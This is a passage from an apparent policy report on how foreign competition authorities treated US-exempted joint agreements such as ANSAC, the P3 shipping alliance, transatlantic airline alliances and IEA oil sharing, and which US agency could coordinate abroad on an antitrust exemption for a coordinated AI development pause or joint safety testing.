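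ANSAC argued that only a combined American seller could break into a market where Solvay had almost 60% of sales. The Commission pointed out that some of ANSAC's members had already sold soda ash in Europe on their own. ANSAC planned to sell about 200,000 tonnes a year, around 5% of demand, which one or two of its members could easily have supplied. ANSAC also forecast that it would charge slightly more than its members would if they sold separately.

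On the same day, the Commission also prohibited rebate schemes that Solvay and its British rival ICI had used to keep competitors out, so it was not simply protecting European producers.

ANSAC also made an environmental argument, which is the part of the case most relevant to AI. Natural soda ash contains less chloride than the synthetic kind, so it causes less pollution. The Commission accepted this but said it had nothing to do with joint selling, because the members could sell the same cleaner product separately. AI developers would likewise have to show that a safety benefit comes from their agreement and not just from their safer models. They have a better answer than ANSAC had, because a developer that pauses alone may just lose customers to a less careful rival.

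The Commission had repeatedly offered to look favourably on an agreement limited to joint storage and transport. ANSAC said that saving costs was its main aim, but it would not give up joint selling. Developers who ask for approval of joint testing and joint delay together might get a similar offer for the testing alone, and should decide in advance whether they would accept it.

ANSAC paid no fine because it had notified the agreement and waited for an answer before using it in Europe. The American pulp producers in *Wood Pulp*, some of whom had the same exemption, went ahead without doing this and were among those fined. Companies can no longer avoid a fine this way because the notification system has ended.

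### Soda ash in India and South Africa

In 1996 India cut its import duty on soda ash to 30%, and ANSAC sold one shipment to a trading company that resold it to Indian buyers. India's six producers complained through their trade association. In Europe the worry had been that ANSAC would charge too much, but the Indian association calculated that the American soda ash would cost buyers 7,245 rupees a tonne, about 12% less than Indian soda ash, according to the Monopolies and Restrictive Trade Practices Commission's *Alkali Manufacturers Association Of India vs American Natural Soda Ash Corporation* (1997).

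The Indian producers cited the European decision as evidence that ANSAC was a cartel. ANSAC replied that European law was irrelevant in India. In September 1996 the Monopolies and Restrictive Trade Practices Commission, which enforced Indian competition law at the time, ordered ANSAC not to export to India as a cartel while the case continued. The producers soon cited this order as a precedent against a Chinese exporter, in the commission's *Alkali Manufacturers Association Of India vs Sinochem International Chemicals Co* (1998). If AI developers lose a case in one country, complainants elsewhere are likely to cite the decision, even where it has no legal force.

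The order against ANSAC lasted almost six years, until the Supreme Court of India set it aside in *M/S Haridas Exports vs All India Float Glass Mfrs. Assn. & Ors* (2002), which decided ANSAC's appeal together with a dispute about Indonesian glass. The court accepted that Indian law could cover an agreement made abroad if it led to a restrictive practice in India. But the court said the law did not let the commission prohibit the mere formation of a cartel abroad, and that nobody had shown that one cheap shipment would harm the public. It even suggested that the Indian producers might be running a cartel themselves.

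The US government had supported ANSAC throughout. Its trade representative had raised the dispute in Delhi a year earlier, according to the USTR's *Indian Supreme Court Opens Door for U.S. Soda Ash Exports* (2002). The court based its decision on Indian law, so it is unclear whether this support influenced the outcome. An AI developer could not rely on that decision today, because later in 2002 India's parliament passed a new competition law that expressly covers agreements made abroad if they affect competition in India.

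ANSAC did worse in South Africa. The competing producer Botswana Ash and a chemicals distributor complained about it in October 1999, and the Competition Commission took up the case in April 2000. ANSAC argued that it was an open and lawful joint venture under American law, that it made shipping cheaper, and that South African law applied only to conduct with harmful effects there. The courts rejected the argument about harmful effects. In 2005 the Supreme Court of Appeal sent the case back to the Competition Tribunal to examine what ANSAC had done.

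By August 2008 the case had gone on so long that the Competition Tribunal of South Africa (2008) was calling it a "Methuselah". The next month ANSAC offered to settle, either because the evidence had gone badly or because its legal costs had grown too high. It said it had made a commercial decision to leave South Africa.

South Africa's Competition Tribunal confirmed the settlement's terms on 4 November 2008 in *Competition Commission and Others v American Natural Soda Ash Corporation and Another*. ANSAC admitted, for the purposes of the settlement only, that its membership agreement eliminated price competition between its members in sales to South Africa. It agreed to pay 9,696,846.96 rand (about $1 million), or 8% of its annual soda ash sales there, to stop exporting to the country within six months, and to let its members sell there independently.

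The penalty was small, and losing the market probably cost ANSAC more. Glassonline, a trade publication, reports that ANSAC then asked the South African trade department for an exemption from the country's competition law so that it could stay in the market. The exemption ANSAC had held since 1983 applied only to US law.

### The P3 shipping alliance

In June 2013 the world's three largest container shipping companies, Maersk of Denmark, MSC of Switzerland and CMA CGM of France, announced that they would pool their ships on routes between Asia, Europe and North America. Under their alliance, the P3 Network, a joint centre would have managed 255 ships and their routes, while each company continued to sell space to customers separately.

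Under US law, a shipping agreement takes effect without formal approval after 45 days unless the Federal Maritime Commission (FMC), an independent regulator, asks for more information or goes to court. The FMC asked for more information about P3, then voted 4–1 to let it take effect on 24 March 2014 (Cozen O'Connor's *A New Era For Vessel Sharing Agreements* (2014)). It concluded that the alliance was unlikely "at this time" to raise costs or reduce service unreasonably, and ordered the companies to file special reports so that it could act if this changed (Professional Mariner's *U.S. approves P3 Network vessel sharing agreement* (2014)). The dissenting commissioner called P3 "in effect a merger".

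In Europe, the three companies judged for themselves that P3 was lawful and then voluntarily discussed it with the European Commission (CMA CGM, 2014). On 3 June, the Commission announced that it did not intend to open proceedings but would remain vigilant (Foo, *EU Antitrust Regulators Will Not Probe Maersk Alliance*).

Two weeks later China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM), which handled merger cases until SAMR took them over in 2018, prohibited the alliance. The companies had applied in September 2013, but the ministry did not accept the application as complete until December. It treated P3 as a merger because the joint centre would have controlled the ships, whereas members of ordinary shipping alliances swap space and run their own ships.

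MOFCOM (2014) calculated that the three companies had 46.7% of capacity between Asia and Europe. P3 would have raised that route's score on a standard index of market concentration from about 890 to about 2,240. The ministry called this "highly concentrated", but according to Skadden's *Navigating Chinese Merger Control* (2014), it would have counted as moderately concentrated under the American guidelines of the time.

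The companies offered several sets of remedies, the last on 9 June. MOFCOM found that the final offer lacked a legal basis and convincing evidence. The partners abandoned P3 on the day of the decision (Maersk's *The P3 Network will not be implemented following decision by China* (2014)). The American clearance remained in force, according to the Federal Maritime Commission's *Commission Statement on the P3 Agreement* (2014).

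The US and Chinese authorities had looked at different routes, so China did not exactly overrule the United States. China was worried about the Asia–Europe route, over which the FMC had no jurisdiction. On the routes the FMC did examine, P3 would have had an average share of 23%, about half its share on the Asia–Europe route (Doyle (2014), in *Commissioner Doyle on P3 Final Decision*). The sharper disagreement was between China and the European Commission, which both had an interest in the Asia–Europe route.

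Industrial policy probably explains part of the difference. P3's three members were all European, so European businesses stood to gain from the alliance, while the China Shipowners' Association campaigned against it. Skadden concludes that national economic concerns were an important factor but not the only one, and notes that South Korea's competition authority was also investigating the alliance.

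The Federal Maritime Commission (FMC) had hosted officials from the European Commission and China in Washington beforehand, in December 2013. The Chinese officials named in the FMC's *FMC Convenes Global Regulatory Summit with Officials from China and European Commission* came from the Ministry of Transport, not MOFCOM. The leader of the European delegation said such meetings were "not forums to discuss particular deals", according to FreightWaves' *Same Players, Different Rules*.

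Even so, the companies could have learned something useful from the head of the Chinese delegation, who told reporters that his ministry would investigate any alliance with more than 30% of a single route for a year. P3's share was far above that. A US agency that arranged talks about an AI agreement would need to find out which Chinese body would decide the case and include it in the talks.

Maersk and MSC tried again without CMA CGM. Their new agreement, 2M, had no joint centre with power over the ships. The FMC let it take effect in October 2014, according to Cargo Business News' *Maersk-MSC vessel-sharing agreement secures FMC approval* (2014), and it began operating in January 2015. By MOFCOM's figures, the two companies together still had 35.8% of Asia–Europe capacity, so the looser structure may have mattered as much as the smaller share.

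AI developers could use this distinction when designing a joint safety body. A body that publishes test results and lets each developer decide how to act on them resembles an ordinary shipping alliance, while one that decides when each developer may train a model resembles P3's joint centre.

### Transatlantic airline alliances

The US Department of Transportation (DOT) can exempt airlines from US antitrust law for international agreements. If an agreement would substantially reduce competition, the DOT can approve it only to meet a serious transport need or secure important public benefits that a less restrictive alternative could not achieve. An AI statute would need a similar test for safety benefits.

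British Airways, American Airlines and Iberia wanted antitrust immunity for a joint business on flights between Europe and North America. They planned to share revenue and jointly manage schedules, prices and capacity. The European Commission sent them formal objections in September 2009 and later asked outsiders to comment on the remedies the airlines had proposed (European Commission 2010).

The DOT and the Commission reviewed the agreement at the same time. The DOT had given tentative approval by the time the Commission was consulting on remedies, according to Business Travel News. On 14 July 2010 the Commission made the airlines' commitments binding and closed its case (Cleary Gottlieb's *EU Competition Report* (2010)). The airlines were still waiting for the DOT's final decision (CAPA's *EU approves oneworld carriers' trans-Atlantic venture* (2010)). They received it six days later and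 began the joint business that autumn, so they never operated under US immunity while the European case was open.

The commitments covered six routes, five from London and one from Madrid. The airlines had to give competitors take-off and landing slots at Heathrow or Gatwick, whichever the competitor preferred. CAPA's *British Airways, American Airlines and Iberia commitments to ensure competition* (2010) reports that these included enough slots for three daily flights to New York and two to Boston. The airlines also offered to let competitors sell tickets that combined flights on different airlines.

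Two other alliances received US antitrust immunity years before they made commitments to the European Commission. The DOT approved the joint business of United, Lufthansa and Air Canada in 2009, and the Commission accepted commitments on the Frankfurt–New York route in 2013. Delta and Air France-KLM had immunity from 2008 and, together with Alitalia, made commitments on three New York routes in 2015. In both cases the airlines worked together for years without knowing what the Commission would require.

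The European commitments on the British Airways venture were due to last ten years. Almost all of them concerned routes from the UK, so after Brexit the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) became responsible for replacing them (Stephenson Harwood's *Atlantic Joint Business Agreement* (2025)). The CMA had opened its own case in 2018. It imposed temporary measures during the pandemic, when nobody could reliably predict demand for flights, and accepted new commitments on 6 August 2025, according to the CMA's *Investigation of the Atlantic Joint Business Agreement*.

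LexisNexis' *UK competition law round-up* (2025) reports that this time the review covered flights from London to Boston, Chicago, Dallas and Miami. The airlines had held US antitrust immunity for 15 years but still had to negotiate with a British authority that had played no part in the original approval. A long-term AI agreement could face the same problem if an authority's powers or a developer's market share changed.

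The airline ventures survived, which is encouraging, but the slot remedy would not work well for a coordinated pause. Slots let a competitor add flights if the alliance cuts its own or raises fares. If AI developers helped a competitor build the model they had agreed not to build, the pause would achieve nothing. The remedy would work better for common release tests, where the developers could promise to give smaller companies access to the same laboratories on the same terms.

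### Sharing oil in an emergency

After the oil crisis of 1973–74, a group of importing countries signed a treaty on energy emergencies and set up the International Energy Agency (IEA) to run it. Each government agreed to keep oil reserves equal to 90 days of net imports and to prepare measures to reduce demand. If supplies fell by at least 7%, the members would share the available oil. GAO's *Status of U.S. Participation in the International Energy Agency's Emergency Sharing System* (1985), a report by Congress's auditors, describes these obligations.

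Governments could not run the sharing system alone because private companies owned most of the oil and tankers. Competing oil companies would have to tell each other and the IEA where their supplies were, then redirect them. In an ordinary market, that would look a lot like dividing up customers.

In 1975 Congress gave the companies a defence to antitrust suits over actions they took under an approved plan. The law required officials to supervise the companies' meetings and keep records, and the defence did not cover anything done to injure competition. The law also had an expiry date, which Congress repeatedly extended. In its 1985 report, the GAO warned that the legal authority for American participation would end on 30 June unless Congress acted.

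The European Commission granted a matching exemption in December 1983 (*Commission Decision Concerning a Proceeding under Article 85 of the EEC Treaty*, 1984) and renewed it in 1994. Companies could therefore follow the same emergency plan with legal protection in both the United States and Europe. This is the only one of the four cases in which a foreign competition authority formally exempted the conduct that American law protected.

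The governments signed a treaty supporting the plan, but the European exemption still came nine years later. The Commission no longer grants individual exemptions, so the companies could not renew theirs the same way today.

The sharing system had never been activated by August 1998, according to the Federal Register (1998), so no real emergency had tested the arrangement. From 1984 the IEA had put more emphasis on releasing oil from reserves, which needs less coordination between companies. The case is good evidence that companies can get approval for an emergency plan in advance, but it doesn't show how courts would have treated a company that used the plan to harm a rival.

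The IEA scheme is a promising model for sharing information about AI threats, since companies would exchange it under government supervision to deal with a danger their governments had already recognised. The scheme fits a pause in AI development less well, because oil companies would have moved a scarce product to the countries that needed it most, whereas AI developers would be creating the scarcity.

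### Why the outcomes differed

The table compares the four cases on points that might explain what happened.

| Agreement | Treaty behind it | Talks between authorities before US approval | Effect on output | Foreign authority with most to lose | Result abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANSAC | None | None known | Members gave up independent exports | European Commission, because glassmakers would have had fewer suppliers to choose from | Refusal in Europe, a six-year block in India, withdrawal from South Africa |
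| P3 | None | A general meeting, without MOFCOM | Joint control of shipping capacity | MOFCOM, because Chinese exporters depended on the Asia–Europe route | No action in Europe, prohibition in China |
| Airline alliances | An EU–US air transport agreement, which did not exempt them | Yes, under a cooperation arrangement between the DOT and the European Commission | Joint control of flights and prices | The European Commission, and later the CMA, because of the London routes | Allowed with commitments |
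| IEA oil sharing | Yes, and the companies' plan carried it out | Yes, between the member governments | Redirected supplies; governments handled cuts in demand | None, since most European Community countries were members | Exempted and renewed |

A treaty seems to have helped companies most when it called for the conduct itself. The oil companies could show the European Commission that member states had already promised to share oil. The air transport agreement helped the airlines less. It opened transatlantic routes and encouraged the authorities to cooperate, but neither side promised to let competitors set fares together.

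Talks were useful when the authorities discussed a particular agreement and could change its terms. The DOT and the European Commission could each see which remedies the other was considering for the airlines. The P3 meeting was too general for that kind of discussion, and the officials who later blocked the alliance do not appear among its delegates. But the airlines could also offer slots at Heathrow, and it is hard to say how far talks would have got without that offer.

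An agreement's effect on output does not reliably predict how foreign authorities will treat it. P3's critics feared that its joint centre would cut capacity, yet two of the three authorities that reached a decision allowed P3 to go ahead. ANSAC offered India more soda ash at a lower price but still spent six years under an injunction. Foreign authorities may object to cheap supply if their own producers complain.

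Competing producers opposed ANSAC in India and South Africa, and Chinese shipowners lobbied against P3. A coordinated pause might not upset foreign rivals much, because Mistral and the Chinese labs would gain time to catch up. Complaints would probably come from customers, such as European software companies that had planned products around the delayed models. Foreign rivals would be more likely to complain about being shut out of threat sharing or joint testing.

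On the four points in the table, a private pause by American developers looks much more like P3 or ANSAC than like the oil plan. No treaty requires it, it would withhold products from foreign customers, and the authorities do not appear to have discussed specific terms. The pause's one advantage is that a credible danger of catastrophe is a stronger reason to cooperate than cheaper shipping.

The oil plan differs from ANSAC on every point at once, so nobody can tell from comparing them which difference mattered most. The cases also span four decades and several legal systems, and the authorities applied different tests. The cases show that foreign authorities can refuse an agreement despite its American protection, and can sometimes approve the same conduct, but not how often either happens.

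### Agreements that met no challenge

The best-known cases make foreign prohibitions look common because authorities publish a decision when they prohibit an agreement but usually leave no record when they take no action. Exempted agreements that foreign authorities left alone are therefore harder to find, though there seem to be many.

The G6 alliance, an agreement among six container shipping lines from the same period as P3, took effect in the United States on 4 April 2014. The European Commission announced that it would not open proceedings against G6 in the same statement that cleared P3, and China did not prohibit the alliance. The G6 lines were smaller than P3's and had already been cooperating between Asia and Europe, so the authorities had some experience of how they behaved.

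Export certificates provide many more examples, since there is no well-known case of a foreign authority punishing conduct that a certificate covered. Some even have foreign support. Colombia Rice Export Quota, an American company known as COL-RICE, has had a certificate since 2012. It auctions the right to export limited amounts of American rice to Colombia duty-free under the two countries' trade agreement, and Colombian rice growers receive part of the proceeds. Colombian officials would therefore have little reason to attack the arrangement.

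Most certificate holders are also too small to matter to foreign authorities, which are unlikely to spend years investigating a group of American cherry growers. Some authorities may never have heard of the agreements, and others may lack the staff or legal power to pursue them, so their inaction does not mean they considered the conduct lawful.

ANSAC met less resistance abroad than its court cases suggest. The American soda ash industry exported more than $500 million worth to nearly 50 countries in 2001, according to the USTR, and ANSAC handled most of its members' exports. Yet the well-known competition cases against it come from only three jurisdictions. An exporter could reasonably have concluded from that record that the exemption was worth having.

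AI developers would be unwise to draw the same conclusion about a pause. ANSAC could give up South Africa and keep selling elsewhere, but if the European Commission or a British court ended a pause early, the models would be free for release in large markets and every other participant would have less reason to keep waiting. Threat sharing is more like the agreements that nobody challenged, since it takes little or nothing away from foreign customers and can continue among the remaining members if one country objects.

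## Which US agency can coordinate with foreign authorities

The US Department of Transportation (DOT), which granted immunity to British Airways and its partners, had a formal arrangement for discussing airline cases with the European Commission. This was partly why the airlines could negotiate in Washington and Brussels at the same time. No US agency has a similar arrangement for AI. If Congress creates an AI certificate, its choice of certifying agency will affect whether anyone in the US government can usefully discuss the certificate with the Commission, the CMA or SAMR.

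To coordinate well, an agency needs four things:

- a cooperation agreement with the foreign authority;
- legal power to share evidence, including the companies' confidential information;
- recognition as a counterpart by the foreign officials who will decide the case;
- power to make the US position hold, so that no other US agency or court contradicts what it has told them.

The Justice Department's Antitrust Division comes closest, but even it has only part of what it would need.

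### The 1991 agreement with Europe

American antitrust officials signed their first formal international cooperation agreement in 1976, with West Germany, according to the US Department of Justice's *U.S. Experience with International Antitrust Enforcement Cooperation*. The agreement with the European Commission, dated 23 September 1991, matters most to AI developers. The Department of Justice publishes its full text.

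Article I recognises only two American competition authorities, the Antitrust Division and the FTC. It also lists the US competition laws that the agreement covers. The two sides can add a law to the list by agreeing in writing, but they can't add an agency this way. If Congress made the Commerce Department the certifying agency for AI, the two sides could easily add the new statute, but they would have to amend the agreement to add the department.

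Under Article II, each side must notify the other when its enforcement may affect the other's important interests. One example in the article is conduct that the other government "required, encouraged or approved", so the Commission would have to notify the US government of a case against companies with a US certificate. It would have to do so before sending the companies formal charges, and early enough to take US views into account. The notice would go to the Antitrust Division or the FTC even if Commerce had issued the certificate.

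The United States has a much weaker duty to warn the Commission about a certificate, because the duty to notify applies to investigations and proceedings under the competition laws, and granting an exemption is neither. The Antitrust Division would have to notify the Commission if the Division took part publicly and formally in another agency's certificate proceeding, but not if it gave its opinion privately.

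Article III requires officials to meet at least twice a year, unless they agree otherwise, and the agenda includes policy changes. Each side must also share significant information about anticompetitive conduct that may warrant action by the other. The agreement defines such conduct as anything that either side's law forbids. The Antitrust Division would therefore normally tell the Commission about a pause that appeared to break Article 101, even if US law exempted it.

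The Schiff–Banks bill would probably prevent the DOJ from sharing the companies' notices with the European Commission. The bill limits what the DOJ can do with the notices, and Article VIII of the 1991 agreement does not require either side to share information that its own law prohibits it from disclosing. Some companies might welcome the secrecy, but it would also stop the DOJ from using their notices to argue for them before the Commission.

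Article IV lets the two sides coordinate their investigations of related conduct. This would be little help with an exempt agreement, because the DOJ would have no investigation to coordinate. Article VII is more useful because either side can ask for prompt consultations on any matter related to the cooperation agreement, explain why they are urgent, and involve the heads of the agencies. The DOJ could use this to discuss a pause before the Commission opened a case.

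### How much weight comity gives a certificate

The 1991 agreement has two comity clauses. Under Article V, known as "positive comity", one side can ask the other to act against conduct in the other's territory. Under Article VI, the more traditional kind, each side considers the other's important interests before it opens a case, decides how broad to make it or chooses a penalty. If the two sides' interests clash, officials consider at least six factors. The table applies them to a Commission case against four American developers that hold a certificate for a six-month pause.

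| Factor | How it would probably apply |
|---|---|
| Where the important conduct takes place | Favours the US, because the developers do most of their training outside the EU |
| Whether the companies meant to affect European customers or competitors | Unclear, because they would want to reduce a global risk but would know that Europeans had to wait |
| How the effects on each side compare | Unclear, because customers on both sides would lose the same models |
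| Whether enforcement would defeat reasonable expectations | Favours the Commission if the certificate warns, as export certificates do, that it gives no protection abroad |
| Conflict with the other side's laws or "articulated economic policies" | Favours the US somewhat, because a fine would frustrate a policy that Congress had adopted |
| Effect on the other side's own enforcement | Little effect, because the US would not be bringing a case |

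Article VI is more generous than *Wood Pulp* because it refers to economic policies, which lets officials give weight to a policy that permits the conduct without requiring it. A certificate might therefore help the companies more in a meeting between officials than in court.

Under Article VI, a government's important interests normally appear in earlier laws, decisions or policy statements. A statute explaining why Congress wanted to slow dangerous development would give American officials solid evidence of such an interest. But the Commission could respond by citing the administration's own description of the exemption request as "moat-digging".

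The European Commission has to consider American interests only as far as its own laws and important interests allow, so it could follow the whole procedure and still fine the companies. National competition authorities and courts are not parties to the agreement and would not have to consider the six factors.

### Why the 1998 agreement would not help

In June 1998, the United States and the European Communities expanded on positive comity in an agreement reproduced in the FTC's *United States and European Communities Agreement on "Positive Comity" in Antitrust Enforcement*. Of the agreements with Brussels, only this one creates an expectation that one side will defer to the other. The Commission would normally suspend its case if the conduct took place mainly in the United States and was aimed mainly at the US market, and if American enforcers could fully remedy the harm. American enforcers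 would have to devote adequate resources to the case and try to finish investigating and obtain a remedy or start proceedings within six months.

But the agreement applies only to conduct that is illegal where it takes place. A certificate would make the pause legal in the United States, so the Commission would have no American case to defer to and would lose one of its few possible reasons for leaving the pause to the US authorities. A worldwide pause might not have qualified anyway, because it would be aimed at Europe as much as at the United States.

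The procedure has also been slow. According to the FTC, the DOJ made the first formal referral in 1997, over complaints that European airlines were favouring their own reservation system over an American rival. The Commission closed its case against Air France in 2000, after the airline promised to treat the American system equally. A six-month pause that began at the time of the referral would have ended more than two years earlier.

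### Sharing evidence

Antitrust agencies can discuss a case with foreign authorities much more easily than they can share the evidence in it. The US *International Antitrust Enforcement Assistance Act* (1994) allows the Attorney General and the FTC to give confidential antitrust evidence to foreign authorities and to gather new evidence for them. No other US agency has this power. In an FTC announcement about the first agreement under the Act, Robert Pitofsky, then the FTC's chair, said the inability to share confidential information had "severely limited" cooperation before the Act.

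The Act requires an agreement with each foreign partner, and the conditions are demanding:

- the partner must offer comparable help in return;
- its laws must protect the evidence at least as well as US law does;
- it can normally use the evidence only to enforce its competition law, and must return it afterwards;
- the Attorney General must publish the proposed agreement for comment at least 45 days before the US enters into it.

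Even with an agreement in place, the Attorney General or the FTC must decide each time that helping would serve the American public interest. Nobody can challenge that decision in court.

Only Australia has such an agreement, an enforcement assistance agreement from April 1999, according to the US Department of Justice's *Antitrust Cooperation Agreements*. Australia could promise comparable help because it had passed mutual assistance laws in 1987 and 1992, which the FTC's text of the agreement cites. Authorities in many other countries had no such powers, which probably explains part of the Act's limited use.

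The agreement with Australia covers conduct even if it is legal in the country asked to help, as the Department of Justice (DOJ) pointed out when announcing it. In theory, Australian officials could therefore ask the DOJ to collect evidence about an AI pause that the US government had certified. The DOJ would presumably refuse on public-interest grounds.

The Act would be a poor fit for a certificate application even if the EU had an agreement. It defines antitrust evidence as material obtained for, or during, an investigation or proceeding under the antitrust laws. Companies applying for an exemption under a new AI statute would probably supply documents for a different purpose. The Act also excludes classified information, which might include the best evidence that a model is dangerous.

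These limits matter less to companies that want approval than to cartel investigators, because companies can give the Commission their own documents and sign confidentiality waivers that let officials on both sides discuss them. Evidence that belongs to the government is harder to share. If a federal laboratory found that a model could help someone build a weapon, the developer could agree to share its trade secrets, but its consent would not declassify the result.

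Mutual legal assistance treaties offer another way to exchange evidence, but they are for criminal cases. They could matter if British prosecutors treated a secret pause as a cartel offence. The companies would be unlikely to choose that route to get approval.

### The 2020 framework and the CMA

The DOJ and the FTC cooperate with the CMA under the *Multilateral Mutual Assistance and Cooperation Framework for Competition Authorities*, a memorandum signed in 2020 that also includes the competition authorities of Australia, Canada and New Zealand. The six agencies intend to coordinate investigations, help arrange voluntary interviews and share whatever information their laws or the companies' waivers allow.

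The framework is not legally binding, and any agency can leave, normally with 60 days' notice. The attached model agreement would go much further. Under it, an authority would try to give an initial response to a request within 14 days, and could compel witnesses to testify for a foreign investigation. The FTC described the framework as the basis for a "contemplated series of agreements" that would allow this. The DOJ's list of agreements doesn't include one with the CMA.

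British law has since become more accommodating. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act added provisions on cooperation with overseas authorities, according to the Department for Business and Trade's *DBT and CMA memorandum of understanding*, which also sets out how the department and the CMA will handle disclosure and requests for investigative help. A full agreement between the DOJ and the CMA should therefore be easier to reach than in 2020, although the American conditions would still apply.

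A more important gap for a pause is that the framework covers only the six agencies and expressly does not commit any other part of their governments. The CMA can decide not to investigate an agreement, but only the Secretary of State can exclude one from the Chapter I prohibition. The Antitrust Division could have an excellent relationship with the CMA and still have no established channel to the Secretary of State, whose signature the developers would need.

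### The memorandum with China

On 27 July 2011 in Beijing, the DOJ and the FTC signed the *Memorandum of Understanding on Antitrust and Antimonopoly Cooperation* with the three Chinese agencies that then shared responsibility for the Anti-Monopoly Law. The memorandum provides for a meeting of senior officials, in principle once a year, and lets an American and a Chinese agency cooperate when they are investigating related matters. The agencies can also seek each other's advice, but the memorandum is "an advisory framework" that creates no legal rights or obligations.

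All three Chinese agencies have since lost that role. China's State Council decided on 13 March 2018 to create SAMR and transfer their competition powers to it, according to the European Commission's account of relations with China. The 2011 memorandum has no clause that automatically replaces an old authority with a new one. Each side states only that it intends to tell the other about significant changes in its authorities.

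The DOJ's list still includes the 2011 memorandum and has no separate entry for SAMR. American officials may well talk to SAMR anyway, and the two sides can still treat the old memorandum as in use. But a developer would need to ask the DOJ who its current contact is before counting on a working channel.

SAMR has kept or built firmer links with the EU and Russia. The European Commission said it would continue cooperating with SAMR as it had with SAMR's predecessors. In May 2026, SAMR and Russia's competition authority signed a memorandum for 2026–27 that includes cooperation on specific cases, according to MLex's *China, Russia sign 2026-27 antitrust cooperation memorandum* (2026).

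None of these arrangements would oblige a foreign authority to accept an American clearance. The agreements with Europe create duties to notify, consult and consider. The British and Chinese memoranda record intentions, and the 1994 Act deals only with evidence. An American official could use these arrangements to get the developers' case heard, but the foreign authority would still decide it under its own law.

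### Comparing the agencies

The table rates five possible lead agencies on their ability to coordinate with the EU, the UK and China. "Strong" means an agency already has most of what it needs, and "none" means it would have to start from the beginning.

| Agency | Cooperation agreement | Power to share evidence | Recognition as a counterpart | Power to make the US position hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
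| Justice Department's Antitrust Division | Strong with the EU, fair with the UK, weak with China | Fair; needs waivers for confidential material outside Australia | Strong | Fair; controls DOJ cases but not suits by states or customers |
| FTC | The same as the Antitrust Division | The same as the Antitrust Division | Strong | Weak; controls only its own cases |
| Commerce Department, including its AI standards centre | None on competition, though it has links on AI testing | Weak; normally needs the companies' consent | Strong with AI institutes, weak with competition authorities | Fair if a statute lets it grant immunity, otherwise weak |
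| State Department | Weak; it can negotiate agreements but has no competition role under the existing ones | None on antitrust evidence | Strong with foreign ministries, weak with competition authorities | Fair; it can speak for the government but cannot stop a lawsuit |
| National security agencies | None on competition | Weak; much of their evidence is classified | None with competition authorities | Weak; they can advise the president but do not enforce antitrust law |

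**The Antitrust Division** is the only agency that can tell the Commission whether the DOJ plans to sue the companies, and it can explain the American exemption to fellow antitrust officials. It would also receive the companies' notices under the Schiff–Banks bill, and the Attorney General already has a role in export certificates and Defense Production Act agreements. Its main weakness is a lack of technical knowledge, since its lawyers can't judge whether a pause is broader than necessary unless someone tells them what the model can do.

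**The FTC** has the same agreements and much the same evidence powers. It has also studied the industry closely. In January 2024 it ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to provide information about their AI partnerships. It brings no criminal cases, so companies might speak to it more freely. But its chair has publicly doubted the companies' motives for seeking an exemption, and would be an awkward advocate for it in Brussels.

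**The Commerce Department** is the strongest candidate on AI itself. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests advanced models. In late 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute, the center and Britain's AISI jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI. It also helped found an international network of government AI institutes whose members include the European Commission's AI Office. If these bodies agreed that a model was dangerous, the developers would have the kind of public evidence that the European Commission's competition guidelines favour.

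But an AI institute's scientists don't decide competition cases. A good relationship with the Commission's AI Office does not give Commerce standing with the Commission's competition department. China is not a member of the network, and Commerce administers the export controls that keep advanced chips from Chinese companies, so Commerce would be a poor choice of agency to ask SAMR for leniency.

An agency outside antitrust enforcement can acquire standing to work with foreign authorities, as the DOT did. When the United States and the EU signed their air transport agreement in 2007, they included an annex on competition that named the DOT and the Commission as partners. The annex provides for meetings, normally twice a year, and for consultations on particular cases. The DOT also notifies the Commission when airlines apply for immunity, a kind of notice the 1991 agreement does not provide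 for. In 2010 the two published a joint study of transatlantic alliances.

Commerce could seek a similar annex for AI, but it doesn't yet have two advantages that the DOT had. Congress had already given the DOT power to grant immunity, so the Commission had a practical reason to talk to it. The annex was also a small part of a much larger agreement on transatlantic flights.

**The State Department** would be most useful if a part of the foreign government other than its competition authority had to act. It could ask a British minister for an exclusion order, or raise a State Council regulation with the Chinese government. It could also negotiate a treaty, which, if precise, would protect the companies better than anything an antitrust agency could arrange. Other US agencies must consult the State Department before concluding a binding international agreement, and formal notifications under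 the 1991 agreement pass through diplomatic channels.

Diplomats could do harm by trying to replace the Antitrust Division in an individual case. Competition officials value their independence and may see a letter from an embassy as political pressure. The South African government's letter in *Gencor* did not delay the Commission's decision.

**The national security agencies** may know most about theft of models and hostile states' plans. They already share intelligence with their British counterparts. But the Commission has to defend its decisions in court and let companies answer the evidence against them, so it could not easily base an exemption on secret material. These agencies would contribute most by declassifying a short statement of the danger for another agency to use, though SAMR would be unlikely to trust it.

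The lead agency should therefore depend on which foreign body will decide. The Antitrust Division should lead with the Commission and the CMA. Diplomats would have to lead on a British exclusion order or a Chinese regulation, with the division explaining the competition issues. Talks with China may also require trade negotiators, since the White House has already bargained with Beijing over SAMR's investigations of American companies.

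### Cooperation in 2026

The agreements' written terms are stable, but the officials who carry them out have changed a great deal. During 2026 Associate Attorney General Stanley Woodward took over direct oversight of the Antitrust Division without a formal announcement, according to Law360's *Woodward Running DOJ Antitrust Division Alarms Observers*. President Trump nominated Adam Candeub to lead the division. Several Democrats questioned Candeub's independence at the confirmation hearing, as Law360's *Senate Panel Presses DOJ Antitrust Pick On Independence* reports.

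In September, Woodward said it would be "blatantly unconstitutional" for the DOJ's leaders simply to defer to unelected officials, according to Law360's *DOJ Official Says Political Appointees Play Antitrust Role*. The FTC is no clear alternative, because a Supreme Court decision has left it as answerable to the White House as the DOJ, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Defends Overlapping Antitrust Authorities*.

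Political control could help or hurt the developers. An official close to the White House can commit the government more reliably than a career lawyer can, at least while White House policy stays the same. But the Commission may give less weight to an American finding that a pause is harmless if it suspects that the companies obtained the finding through lobbying. A certificate with published reasons and test results would reduce that suspicion.

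Both agencies have also lost experienced staff, and those who remain have become more hesitant, according to Law360's *'Experience Drain' Leaves FTC, DOJ Staffers More Hesitant*. This is a problem for international cooperation, which depends heavily on officials who know each other because so much of it is voluntary. A new lawyer can quickly learn the terms of the 1991 agreement but may need years to develop reliable contacts in Brussels.

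A dispute about Canada in September showed how quickly politics might affect this work. The Wall Street Journal reported that Lynda Marshall, head of the Antitrust Division's international section, had told officials to stop cooperating with Canada on cases and policy. Two days later, section chiefs received an email asking for lists of their joint work with Canada, according to *Lynda Marshall Orders Pause in United States Department Of Justice Antitrust Division* (Turner, 2026). The two countries were in a tariff fight at the time.

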